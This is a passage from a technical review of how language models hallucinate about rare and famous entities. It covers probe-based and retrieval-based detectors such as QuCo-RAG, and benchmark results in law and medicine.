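|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 65.1% | 58.7% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8% | 55.4% | 64.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.9% | 45.5% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.0% | 42.0% | 41.8% |

Famous wrong options lowered Claude's and Gemini's scores by 6 to 7 points but barely affected those of the two smaller models. In another version, the right answer was "None of the above" and the wrong options were one very popular name and two unpopular ones. Models chose the popular name 34% of the time and "None of the above" 11% of the time, which leaves 55% for the two unpopular names, or about 27% each. The famous name had a modest pull, but the main problem was that models preferred any name to "None of the above".

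Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, found that models don't simply choose the more famous person. They wrote 2,925 questions that describe a scientist in terms that fit two similar people, then add a fact that rules one out. For example, a description might fit both Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi until it says that the physicist did not formulate special relativity. A model could still choose Einstein because it associates him strongly with the theory.

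The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61% of questions, but every model made fewer errors on those.

| Error rate | Wrong scientist more famous | Wrong scientist not more famous |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low reasoning | 17.4% | 34.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 34.7% | 41.3% |

A likely reason is that ruling out the wrong scientist requires a fact about that person, and the model has learned more facts about famous people. Fame can therefore help a model reject a wrong answer, although it can also make the model more likely to choose one.

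Many of the errors weren't due to missing knowledge. When Hu and colleagues asked separately about the deciding fact for each scientist, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered both questions correctly in 61% of the cases where it had chosen the wrong person. With both scientists' profiles in the prompt, its error rate fell from 23.9% to 0.2%. These errors were hard to detect with monitors. On Llama 3.1 8B, probes and other internal-state methods scored between 0.57 and 0.66, and methods that compare several answers scored between 0.53 and 0.58.

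Which person a model associates with a fact seems to depend on how often the training text links the two. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained three models further on facts about invented people. When two people shared a fact, they repeated one person's link to it more often than the other's. The more they repeated it, the more the models favoured that person when a question mentioned the fact. The shift in average log-probability rose from 0.03 to 0.23 in Qwen2.5 and from 0.01 to 0.56 in Ministral-3, but only from 0.00 to 0.06 in Llama 3.2.

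In one natural example, a model had to choose between Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart as the musician who recorded for Warner Bros. but didn't play with the All-Stars. The second clue rules out Clapton, but the model chose him anyway, perhaps because it links him more strongly with Warner Bros.

Tong and colleagues used this idea to build a two-stage monitor. It first finds the phrase that most affects the model's preference between two candidate answers, then removes that phrase and repeats the search on the rest of the question. If a misleading phrase caused the error, the model tends to switch to the other answer and depend strongly on the clue that was already in the question. If the original answer was right, removing the phrase that most supported it usually just makes the model unsure.

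A classifier trained on these changes scored 0.91 on the scientist questions for which Llama 3.1 8B knew both facts, compared with 0.73 for the best probe. Over all the scientist questions, the classifier scored 0.79 and the best probe 0.66. The method is slow because it runs the model many times per question, although the researchers found shortcuts that lost little accuracy. It also needs an alternative answer and a question with several clues, unlike "When was Dante born?", which has almost nothing to remove except the name.

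### Training a model to refuse

Developers can try to prevent these errors by training a model to refuse. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, researchers trained Llama to refuse 1,000 questions it had answered with unassociated errors and to keep answering 1,000 it had got right. On new questions, it refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors and 28% of those that had led to associated errors. It also refused 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

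The model therefore refused associated errors no more often than correct answers. When trained on associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new associated errors and 23.5% of unassociated ones.

The effect on users would depend on the subjects they ask about. The table applies the refusal rates from the first kind of training to 100 questions in each popularity group.

| Before → after training | Least popular subjects | Most popular subjects |
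|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 5 → 4 | 52 → 37 |
| Unassociated errors | 94 → 17 | 34 → 6 |
| Associated errors | 1 → 1 | 14 → 10 |
| Share of given answers that are wrong | 95% → 83% | 48% → 31% |

Among popular subjects, the share of errors that are associated errors would rise from 29% to about 62%. For the least popular subjects, the model would give far fewer wrong answers, but most of the answers it still gave would be wrong. These figures assume equal refusal rates in both groups. If the model learned to refuse whenever a name was unfamiliar, it would probably lose more than one of the five correct answers about obscure people.

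In the surname experiment, Wang and colleagues trained models to say "I don't know" about people they hadn't seen. As the link between surnames and attributes grew stronger, the models refused less often and recalled fewer facts about the people they had seen. Models with a billion parameters did no better than models with 100 million.

### Matching the signal to the error

An operator can roughly predict the kind of error by asking the model a few other questions about the subject whose answers are known, then asking the original question several times. If the model gets nearly all the other questions wrong, the subject is unfamiliar, and even a consistent answer may be a guess from the name. If it gets most of them right and repeats the disputed answer, a competing association may be the cause, though the answer could also be correct. Page views can't replace this check, because a rare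 subject can have a strong misleading association, and the model may not have learned every fact about a famous one.

The middle row of the table has the weakest support. It rests mainly on a few traced prompts, such as the question to Claude about Andrej Karpathy's papers.

| Subject | Typical error | Signals that can detect it | Signals that tend to miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | A different guess each time, or one repeated guess based on the name or type of question, such as "baseball" for Masahito Noto | Probes and popularity warn that the subject is unfamiliar; repeated sampling catches guesses that vary | Repeated sampling misses a guess that stays the same; familiarity signals can't pick out the few correct answers |
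| Partly known | A plausible detail that belongs to someone else, such as a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write | A probe on the answer, or repeated sampling if the detail varies | Signals that measure only whether the name is familiar |
| Famous, with a competing association | A true association given in answer to the wrong question, such as Chicago as Obama's birthplace | A last-token probe, weakly; removing phrases, if the question has several clues; a second model that doesn't make the same error | Popularity and token probability; repeated sampling is weak |

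## Using corpus counts and retrieval to decide when to check

The monitors described so far look for signs of error in the model or its answers. Another approach uses outside evidence, such as how often an entity appears in a large corpus, to decide when to look something up. This lookup, called retrieval, searches a collection of documents and adds the best passages to the prompt. Retrieving for every question takes time and costs money, and it can make some answers worse.

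### A popularity threshold

Mallen and colleagues proposed an early rule of this kind in the study that introduced PopQA. The system retrieves a paragraph from Wikipedia if the subject's Wikipedia page views are below a threshold, and otherwise the model answers from memory. They set a separate threshold for each type of question, such as directors or birthplaces, by choosing the value that gave the highest accuracy on development questions.

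The rule can improve accuracy because retrieval corrects some answers and introduces errors in others. The table divides the PopQA questions by whether GPT-3 answered correctly with and without the top search result.

| | Right with retrieval | Wrong with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Right from memory | 24% | 10% |
| Wrong from memory | 17% | 49% |

Retrieving every time raised accuracy from 34% to 41%, but a perfect rule for choosing when to retrieve would have reached 51%. When retrieval turned a correct answer into a wrong one, the retrieved paragraph contained the right answer only 14% of the time, compared with 42% overall. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), retrieval is useful when it removes more uncertainty than it adds. A high risk of error is therefore not enough to justify a search, because the search may be just as likely to fail.

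The best version of the rule scored 46.5%, 5.3 points above any method that treated all questions alike. For popular subjects, it had GPT-3 write its own background passage before answering. The rule also cut the cost of using GPT-3 by about half. On EntityQuestions, where most subjects are obscure, it cut the cost by 15% without losing accuracy. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gained little, because their memory was so poor that they needed to retrieve almost every time.

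Popularity was a weaker guide in a later test. In *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG*, Marina, Ivanov and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to decide when Llama 3.1 8B should retrieve. On TriviaQA, with a classifier that used only page views, the model retrieved for 15% of questions and answered 63.2% correctly. It answered 63.6% correctly when it never retrieved and 61.0% when it always did, while a perfect rule for when to retrieve would have reached 73.6%. On Natural Questions, the page-view classifier chose retrieval for 92% of questions, and the model did about as well as when it always retrieved.

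The classifier seems to have learned whether retrieval helps on a whole question set, but not which questions need it. It roughly matched methods based on the model's uncertainty while needing fewer model calls, but those methods were also far from the perfect rule.

A page-view threshold also misses entities that are rare in other ways. Pengpun, Khanuja and Neubig (2026), in *Think Before You Link*, studied systems that match a name in a text, together with the accompanying image, to the right Wikipedia page in five Asian languages. The leading system's accuracy was 81% overall, but about 43% for the 5% of entities with the fewest page views and 44% for the 5% with the fewest Wikidata statements. Across 15 measures of rarity, the bottom 5% on one measure shared an average of only 37% of its entities with the bottom 5% on another.

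### QuCo-RAG's two checks

*QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses infini-gram counts from OLMo 2's training corpus instead of page views. It checks the question before the model answers, then checks each sentence the model writes.

For the first check, the system extracts the entities in the question and counts how often each appears in the corpus. It retrieves if the average is below 1,000:

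(1 ÷ m) × Σ freq(eᵢ) < 1,000

Here m is the number of entities and freq(eᵢ) is the count for entity i. The system searches Wikipedia using the original question and adds the top three passages to the prompt.

For the second check, a small language model breaks each new sentence into claims with a head entity, a relation and a tail entity, such as "Dante", "born in" and "Florence". The system counts how often the head and tail occur within 1,000 tokens of each other, and retrieves if the lowest count is below 1:

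min cooc(head, tail) < 1

One pair that never occurs together is enough to trigger a search. The search query contains the head and the relation but leaves out the suspect tail. The model then rewrites the sentence using the results.

Min and colleagues give the example question "Who is the mother of the director of film Polish-Russian War?" Without retrieval, OLMo 2 named the wrong director, Igor Maslennikov, and invented a mother for him. With QuCo-RAG, the first check found that the film's title was rare, so the system ran a search, and the model named the right director, Xawery Żuławski. The model then gave his mother's name as Anna Żuławski. The second check found no passage containing both names, so the system searched for "Xawery Żuławski mother" and the model gave the right answer, Małgorzata Braunek.

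A pair count depends on the answer as well as the subject, unlike page views. But if the subject's name never appears in the corpus, the count is zero for every answer, so the check flags right and wrong answers alike.

The researchers tested QuCo-RAG on 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require combining several facts. With the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, it got 32.7% of answers exactly right, compared with 25.3% for the best rival method. Removing the first check lowered the score to 30.2%, and removing the second lowered it to 27.6%.

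The counts also seem useful for models whose training data is secret. Using the same OLMo 2 counts, QuCo-RAG raised GPT-5-chat's score from 50.1% to 59.7%, while searching once for every question raised it to only 51.0%.

### Scores by entity frequency

Min and colleagues also sorted the questions by the average corpus count of their entities. They compared QuCo-RAG with two methods that use the model's own signals. FLARE searches when the model gives a token a low probability, and DRAGIN combines uncertainty about tokens with attention signals. The table gives the percentage of exact matches for the 7-billion-parameter model.

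| Average count | Questions | No retrieval | One search | FLARE | DRAGIN | QuCo-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 12.8 | 13.9 | 11.1 | 12.2 | 22.8 |
| 1–10 | 117 | 11.1 | 20.5 | 13.7 | 13.7 | 28.2 |
| 11–50 | 119 | 13.4 | 25.2 | 17.6 | 15.1 | 26.9 |
| 51–100 | 66 | 27.3 | 18.2 | 25.8 | 36.4 | 34.8 |
| 101–500 | 198 | 23.2 | 21.2 | 28.3 | 23.7 | 32.8 |
| 501–1,000 | 71 | 29.6 | 40.8 | 33.8 | 35.2 | 39.4 |
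| 1,000–5,000 | 141 | 24.1 | 29.1 | 31.2 | 31.9 | 41.8 |
| Over 5,000 | 108 | 25.9 | 29.6 | 27.8 | 29.6 | 42.6 |

The researchers conclude that internal signals work best for moderately rare entities, which they attribute to the model's partial knowledge. In their account, the model has too little information about the rarest entities to detect its uncertainty, and they suggest that it becomes overconfident about common ones.

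The middle bands are too small to support this. DRAGIN's best result, in the 51–100 band, is 24 correct answers out of 66, compared with 23 for QuCo-RAG and 18 for the model without retrieval. Combining the bands gives a steadier estimate of how many percentage points each method gained over no retrieval.

| Average count | One search | FLARE | DRAGIN | QuCo-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | +4.4 | 0.0 | +0.7 | +12.8 |
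| 11–1,000 | +2.6 | +3.7 | +2.9 | +10.4 |
| Over 1,000 | +4.4 | +4.8 | +6.0 | +17.3 |

FLARE and DRAGIN gained least on the rarest entities, as the researchers say, and most on the common ones. Their scores dropped in the highest bands partly because those questions were also harder for the model without retrieval.

Final accuracy also depends on what a method searches for, so it doesn't directly measure how well the method detects errors. DRAGIN searched 1.26 times per question in the zero band, about as often as in every other band. In the Polish-Russian War example, FLARE and DRAGIN both searched, but their queries contained the wrong director's name. DRAGIN had missed the first error and then searched for "Igor Maslennikov mother".

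Some of QuCo-RAG's lead probably comes from differences in setup. It scored 27.6% with only its first check, compared with 23.7% for one search per question, and Min and colleagues credit selective searching for the difference. But when the average count is below 1,000, the first check always searches with the original question, just as the one-search method does. When the average is above 1,000, it doesn't search, and the model did worse on those questions without a search than with one. Combining the relevant columns of the table gives an expected score of about 22%, so something else, such as the prompt or generation settings, probably added about 5 points.

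DRAGIN has also done much better elsewhere. Marina and colleagues report that it raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on 2WikiMultihopQA from 31.8% to 45.6%, but Min and colleagues found that it lowered the score of the similar Llama 3 8B from 29.5% to 27.9%. The two studies scored answers differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference in DRAGIN's effect.

The results for the rarest entities fit the earlier finding by Vazhentsev and colleagues that token probabilities fail on these entities. These results don't show that probes fail too, because neither FLARE nor DRAGIN uses a trained probe.

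### The right names in the wrong relation

Min and colleagues tested detection more directly. They took 200 wrong final answers from each of two question sets and had GPT-5.2 mark the hallucinated sentences. The second check had flagged 95 of the 202 marked sentences on 2WikiMultihopQA (47%) and 95 of 183 on HotpotQA (52%). The sample leaves out hallucinations that the check caught and the search then corrected, so the check's overall detection rate could be higher. The test also doesn't show how often the check flagged true sentences.

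Of the sentences the co-occurrence check missed, 59% on 2WikiMultihopQA and 68% on HotpotQA linked two entities that occur together in the corpus but in a different relation. The claim that Obama was born in Chicago would pass, for example, because Obama and Chicago occur together. A co-occurrence check is therefore weak against associated hallucinations, which probes and token probabilities also tend to miss.

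The researchers tried an extension that also counts the exact phrase formed by the head, relation and tail. If the two entities occur together but the phrase never appears, the system searches anyway.

| | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated sentences flagged | 47% → 77% | 52% → 81% |
| Exact matches | 31.5% → 33.6% | 35.4% → 37.8% |
| Searches per question | 2.43 → 3.68 | 2.70 → 3.74 |

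The accuracy gain is modest given the 39% to 51% increase in searches. The extension probably also flags many true sentences, because few writers would use a phrase like "Xawery Żuławski mother Małgorzata Braunek".

A count of zero can also be misleading. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) notes that exact matching misses text with different punctuation, and that the OLMo 2 index leaves out the data from the final stage of pretraining. A failed query can look like a zero, so a system should confirm that the index is working before treating a zero as evidence. *Counting Clues* (2025) adds that infini-gram estimates co-occurrence, rather than counting it exactly, when one of the names appears more than 500,000 times. Such an estimate could easily miss the few passages that mention both a famous city and an obscure painter.

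Aliases cause false alarms too, for example when the model writes "NYC" and the corpus has "New York City". The PopQA results show that an unnecessary search can replace a right answer with a wrong one, though Min and colleagues consider these false alarms acceptable because the extra search takes only a little time.

### Does unfamiliar wording predict errors?

A simpler approach is to count short sequences of tokens, called n-grams, without identifying any entities. In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) counted how often the n-grams in each question and answer appeared in the training corpus of two RedPajama models, and tested whether the counts predicted hallucinations.

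The counts were poor predictors on their own. For open-domain questions, the frequency of the question's wording had an AUROC of about 0.6, and the model's token probabilities did better. One reason is that even ordinary phrases, such as "asked king to send him", are often missing from a huge corpus. In Natural Questions, 21% of the four-token sequences and 44% of the five-token sequences never appeared in the corpus.

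The researchers then trained classifiers on token probabilities with and without the counts. The test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so guessing would score 50%. The table gives the accuracy of a small decision tree for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Question set | Probabilities only | Probabilities and counts |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 77.3% | 78.1% |
| Natural Questions | 58.8% | 72.7% |
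| CoQA (answers taken from a supplied passage) | 71.2% | 72.8% |

The gains on TriviaQA and CoQA are no larger than the variation between runs. The larger gain on Natural Questions may come from test sets of only 33 answers, since the published averages over five runs are all consistent with that size. A simple cut-off on token probability also scored 64.2%, which makes the improvement look smaller.

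Some of the benefit may come from recognising badly formatted output. A branch of one tree isolated 57 hallucinations, and in all three published examples the model had started a new question instead of answering. Counts can catch that kind of failure, but the failure has little to do with whether the model knows a rare fact.

### Searching for rare entities

Retrieval can make up for low exposure if the search finds the right page. When Kandpal and colleagues gave GPT-Neo models three paragraphs from a Wikipedia search, accuracy rose at every level of exposure, and most on rare questions. But the search was somewhat less likely to find the answer when the corpus had few relevant documents.

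A search is more likely to fail when there are fewer relevant documents to find. Suppose a search has a 40% chance of finding each relevant passage, independently of the others. If there are ten such passages, it finds at least one 99% of the time, compared with 40% if there is only one.

The type of search also matters. BM25, a standard keyword method, ranks passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. Dense retrievers convert the query and each passage into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and return the passages whose embeddings are closest to the query's. They can find passages that use different words from the query, but they may confuse unfamiliar names.

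Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RPDR*, compared these methods on PopQA. The table shows how often the answer appeared in the top ten passages. NV-Embed is a large dense retriever, and RPDR is a smaller one that the researchers trained on questions about less popular entities.

| Entity frequency | BM25 | NV-Embed | RPDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–100 | 62.6% | 55.0% | 74.5% |
| 100–10,000 | 46.2% | 63.5% | 76.8% |
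| Over 10,000 | 53.8% | 89.9% | 81.3% |

NV-Embed finds the answer for 90% of questions about common entities but 55% about rare ones, so an operator who tested it on famous subjects would badly overestimate how well it works in a niche field. BM25 does better than NV-Embed on the rarest group of entities, probably because an unusual name is a very specific keyword.

RPDR shows that training can narrow the gap. The researchers kept only the training questions whose text another model could reconstruct from their embeddings. A version trained on randomly chosen rare questions found 66.8% of answers in the rarest group, compared with 52.3% for the original retriever, so most of the gain came from training on rare entities rather than from how the questions were selected.

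A model can still answer incorrectly when retrieval finds a passage containing the answer. GPT-3.5 answered 23% of the rarest questions correctly from memory, 31% with BM25 retrieval and 41% with RPDR retrieval. But BM25 lowered its accuracy on questions about common entities from 50% to 43%.

Shared names are a particular problem for retrieval. In one example, the starting retriever searched for the birthplace of Pope John XIX, who was born in Rome, and returned a page about John X of Antioch, who was born in Syria. A model that relied on this page would give a wrong answer backed by a real source.

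In *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP*, Chen, Gudipati and colleagues (2021) found that when two entities shared a name, retrievers were twice as likely to return the wrong documents for the less popular one. *Automatic Creation of Named Entity Recognition Datasets by Querying Phrase Representations* (2022) gives an example in which retrievers returned documents about the technology company Apple for questions about a British rock band of the same name.

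Rarity alone may be less of a problem than rarity combined with ambiguity. *Robustness Evaluation of Entity Disambiguation Using Prior Probes* (2021) found that programs for identifying entities had the most trouble with names that were both uncommon and ambiguous, and relatively little with uncommon names that belonged to only one entity. Adding a date, profession or place to the query could help with a shared name, as long as the detail doesn't come from the model's own wrong answer.

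A search can also fail because of how a name is spelled. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 50 of RPDR's failures and attributed 72% to names with complex forms or rare characters, and 24% to ambiguous questions. A program that chose between BM25 and RPDR for each question raised the success rate for the rarest group from 74.5% to 79.1%.

Some models also use search results better than others. In the entity-matching study by Pengpun and colleagues, adding a dense retriever raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from 84.2% to 87.9%, but lowered that of the version without reasoning from 83.5% to 82.9%. In their best system, failed retrieval accounted for 72% of the remaining errors.

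Before anyone asks a question, an operator may be able to identify entities that a retriever is likely to miss. Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *With Argus Eyes*, trained small models to predict from an entity's embedding how often a retriever would find it. The predictions correlated with the actual success rate at 0.64 to 0.78, depending on the retriever. The tests used searches based on related topics, such as finding a particular church from a description of Romanesque architecture, so entities the retriever missed might still be easy to find by name. The study also didn't separate rare entities from common ones.

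Adding background text about the high-risk entities to the index improved search results for all eight retrievers tested. But the text came from Wikipedia, which has no articles on many local court rulings and discontinued drugs.

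## Deciding what to trust in medicine and law

Wikipedia may have no article on a local court ruling that a housing lawyer cites every week, and few web pages may mention a drug that a hospital pharmacist handles every day. Specialists therefore can't judge how often a model has seen an entity by how familiar it is to them.

Many monitors are trained on short trivia answers, but a doctor may want a page of advice that names ten drugs, and a lawyer may want an argument with a citation in every sentence. Missed errors also do more harm in these fields. While a false alarm wastes a few minutes of someone's time, a missed error can end up in a prescription or a court filing.

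### Famous cases and ordinary ones

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) provides the most detailed evidence on prominence in law, but the models it tested are now several generations old. It tested GPT-4 and three other models on thousands of US federal cases from the Supreme Court, the appeals courts and the district courts, where most federal cases begin. On average, the models made the fewest errors about Supreme Court cases and the most about district court cases, but the pattern varied a lot between questions, as GPT-4's error rates show.

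| Question | Supreme Court | Appeals courts | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which court decided the case? | 0% | 49% | 83% |
| Who wrote the opinion? | 80% | 96% | 92% |
| What is the case's citation? | 69% | 47% | 27% |
| Does the case exist? | 18% | 13% | 5% |

The first row exaggerates the effect of prominence. There is one Supreme Court but 13 federal appeals courts and 94 district courts, so a model that named the Supreme Court by default would get every case in the first column right. Even Llama 2, the weakest of the four models overall, was wrong about only 0.5% of those cases.

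The last two rows have the opposite pattern, but they don't show that GPT-4 knew district court cases better. All the cases in the last row were real, so a model could avoid errors by always saying yes. The citation figures may reflect refusals. When asked to quote from district court opinions, GPT-3.5 had an error rate of 0% without example answers in the prompt and 100% with them. It almost certainly declined to answer without the examples and guessed when it had them.

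Comparing Supreme Court cases with each other avoids some of these problems. Dahl and colleagues ranked them by a score that rises when other well-cited cases cite them. For three of the four models, most of the drop in errors came in a sharp fall above about the 90th percentile. Errors were more common for the oldest and newest cases than for those from the 1950s and 1960s.

A court's reputation was a less reliable guide to how accurate the models were. Lawyers generally consider the appeals court for the District of Columbia the most influential of the appeals courts, but the models did worst on its cases.

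The researchers also measured confidence as the share of ten sampled answers that agreed with the model's main answer. All four models were overconfident. When asked who wrote an opinion, GPT-4 was right for 20% of Supreme Court cases and 8% of district court cases. Its average confidence, calculated here by adding its calibration error to its accuracy, was roughly 66% and 40%. Confidence was therefore lower for more obscure cases, but still far too high. These figures don't show whether GPT-4 was more confident in its correct district court answers than in its wrong ones.

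### Invented laws and real ones

Several newer tests compare kinds of law, places or model versions, so they provide only indirect evidence about prominence. But they show that the best models now invent far fewer legal sources. *NitiBench+* (2026) asked models about Thai law and counted citations to laws or sections that don't exist. Answering from memory, Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of the 6,157 sections it cited, and Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940. GLM 5.3 Flash, a weaker model, invented 14.9%, and a version with extra legal training invented 11.1%.

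This test can't detect a citation to a real section that has nothing to do with the question. If a law has 300 sections, any number from 1 to 300 matches a real one, so a bad guess can easily pass. This may be why most of the invented citations named laws that don't exist.

Court decisions have no such sequence, and models seem to know them less well than laws. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) found that 66.9% of the precedents in models' answers were hallucinated, compared with 14.8% of the laws. A likely reason is that textbooks and judgments cite an article of a major code far more often than they cite most precedents.

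The obscurity of the cases a model cites can be misleading. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 legal drafting tasks. About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were invented or had the wrong case name. The rate fell to 1.23% for a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1.

GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases, with a median of over 500 citations. One GPT-4o model cited more obscure cases, with a median of 105 citations, but invented fewer. These tasks let the model cite whichever cases it could recall, so the error rate could be much higher when a lawyer asks about a particular obscure ruling.

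*Place Matters* (Curran, Sporne and colleagues, 2025) tested three models from late 2024 on the same everyday legal problems, set in Los Angeles, London or Sydney. Hallucination rates differed significantly between the cities. Answers were also more accurate when more of the ten sampled answers agreed.

*AI for Statutory Simplification* (2025) tested knowledge of US state labour law without retrieval. Accuracy ranged from 32% for Louisiana to 59% for Mississippi, which has fewer people, so an operator shouldn't assume that a model knows a larger state's law better. The researchers call the differences between states a puzzle.

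Telling a model not to guess only partly solves the problem. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tests whether models can recover the authorities that a court cited in a real opinion. When told to admit uncertainty, Llama 3.1 8B declined 37% of the time, but hardly any of its remaining citations matched the court's. Some of the unmatched citations could still have been relevant cases that the court didn't cite.

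### Routine blood tests with invented codes

In medicine, *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the link between rarity and hallucination. The researchers had three models label phrases in hospital discharge summaries with codes from SNOMED CT, a standard list that gives each clinical concept its own number. When the researchers marked the phrases in advance, 14% of the codes from GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 and 19% of those from Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't exist.

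The researchers then used software to count how often each concept appeared in 100,000 discharge summaries. The correlation between this frequency and the rate of invented codes was −0.04, which was statistically significant but far too weak to predict which codes a model would invent.

Frequency in hospital notes is a poor measure of exposure during pretraining. The notes are confidential, so few are likely to be in a model's training text. The models also needed to have seen a concept together with its code, which doctors rarely write out. As with Dante and Florence, how often the two appear together matters more than how often either appears. MCHC, a measurement of the haemoglobin in red blood cells, is part of a routine blood count, yet it was among the phrases for which models most often invented codes. Many web pages explain what MCHC measures, but probably few give its SNOMED number.

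The researchers appear to have calculated the correlation from raw counts. This may also have weakened it, because raw counts can cause the same problem as raw page views did in the comparison with KEEN.

The correlation also covers only codes that don't exist. Claude Opus got 45% of the codes right and invented 14%, and the other 41% were real but wrong. The analysis therefore left out about three quarters of the model's errors, which could depend more on exposure. Some of these may not be true errors, because much of the answer key came from software made by the researchers' employer, which sells a competing product.

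The models invented slightly more codes for more specific concepts, with a correlation of 0.09. Born and colleagues suggest that training text contains the codes for general concepts more often. The test did not include drugs, so it provides no direct evidence about rare medicines.

References to research papers follow the expected pattern more clearly. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) found that GPT-4.1 gave more accurate details for computer science papers with more citations, and reproduced them almost word for word above about 1,000 citations. Few papers on a rare disease are likely to be cited that often. The test required an answer in a fixed format that didn't allow "I don't know", so it measures the model's knowledge better than it measures how often the model would invent a reference in normal use.

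### Checking names as the model writes them

A long medical answer can contain a correct drug name, an invented trial and a wrong date, so one risk score for the whole answer isn't much help. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built probes that score each token for hallucination risk as the model writes it.

To train them, the researchers had models write long, detailed answers on many subjects. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the names, dates, citations and similar details and searched the web for each one. It labelled each detail as supported, not supported or lacking enough information, and every token took the label of the detail it belonged to.

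The simplest version is a logistic probe on the hidden state of each token. A detail's risk is the highest score among its tokens, because the error may be in only one of them, such as the last two digits of "born in 2002". A stronger version also trains small additions to the model's weights (LoRA). The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B. LongFact contains general questions similar to the training questions, while HealthBench contains medical questions that the researchers kept out of training.

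| Signal | LongFact AUROC | HealthBench AUROC | HealthBench errors caught with 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 26% |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 65% |
| Probe with LoRA | 0.90 | 0.91 | 71% |

The probes did as well on medical answers as on general ones, and much better than semantic entropy. But even the best probe missed 29% of the hallucinated details while flagging a tenth of the supported ones. The researchers don't consider it reliable enough for real use. In a separate test with short questions, withholding risky answers reduced hallucinations meaningfully only when about half of the correct answers were withheld too.

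The labels are a bigger concern for rare entities. The researchers treated a detail as hallucinated if the web search didn't find enough to confirm it. So if a model correctly names a small clinic that has no website, the label is likely to be wrong. A probe trained on such labels could learn to flag anything obscure, and a test that uses the same labels would count those flags as correct. The main results don't separate familiar entities from obscure ones, so they don't show how large this effect is.

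The labels contain errors even for details that a search can settle. A human checker agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of 50. When the researchers inserted known errors into text from Wikipedia, the labelling process caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

The method is also designed to catch invented details, so it can miss errors in how real things are related. If an answer recommends a real drug for a disease the drug doesn't treat, there is no invented name to flag. The probes may catch some of these relational errors because the labelling process sometimes marked whole phrases, but the researchers identify them as a core limitation.

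### When a monitor leaves its training data

The HealthBench result suggests that a monitor trained on general questions can work in medicine, but two other studies found that monitors failed almost completely on new data.

*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined detectors on RAGTruth, a collection of answers that models wrote from supplied documents or data. One leading method, ReDeEP, had an AUROC of 0.73 over all the answers from Llama 2 7B, but only 0.40 to 0.64 when the three tasks were scored separately.

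A monitor could get most of the overall score by recognising the task. When Llama 2 had to turn structured data into text, 86% of its answers contained hallucinations, compared with about half on the other tasks. Labelling every answer to the data task as a hallucination scored 0.71. A monitor that detects only rarity takes the same shortcut, but relies on the type of entity instead of the type of task.

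A logistic probe did better on RAGTruth, scoring 0.80, but fell to 0.51 on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. Other detectors also scored close to chance on the new data.

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained classifiers on the activity of individual neurons in five small models. They used questions from six areas, including trivia, law and finance, but not medicine. AUROC averaged 0.78 when training and test questions came from the same area and 0.56 when they came from different areas. Classifiers trained on trivia scored 0.58 on law.

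The researchers conclude that different neurons signal hallucination in different areas of knowledge. That may be true, but the question format changed along with the subject. The trivia questions needed a written answer, while the legal questions asked the model to choose a court's holding (its decision on a point of law) from a list. Transfer between law and science was much better, at 0.70 to 0.72. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest this is because both rely on structured reasoning, but both sets of questions were also multiple choice.

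| Study | What changed | What counted as an error | AUROC, familiar → new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeso and colleagues | General subjects to medicine, both with long answers | A detail that a web search couldn't confirm | 0.90 → 0.91 |
| Dubanowska and colleagues | Three writing tasks to questions about short passages | A claim that the supplied text didn't support | 0.80 → 0.51 |
| Vaddi and Vaddi | Subject, and often question format | A wrong answer on a standard test | 0.78 → 0.56 |

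The results are consistent if probes can handle a new subject but not a new task or a new definition of an error. The probes in the first row were tested on the same kind of answer they were trained on, labelled the same way, and the model may represent an unfamiliar name similarly whether it belongs to a drug or a film. Their training questions also covered many subjects, so medicine wasn't entirely new. Obeso and colleagues found that the form of the answer matters, since probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones.

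A hospital whose assistant writes long answers could therefore reasonably start with a probe trained on general long answers, but a law firm that asks a model to choose between listed holdings should train its own probe. Both still need to test their probes on rare entities, because the table doesn't report results for rare and common entities separately.

### The cost of an unchecked answer

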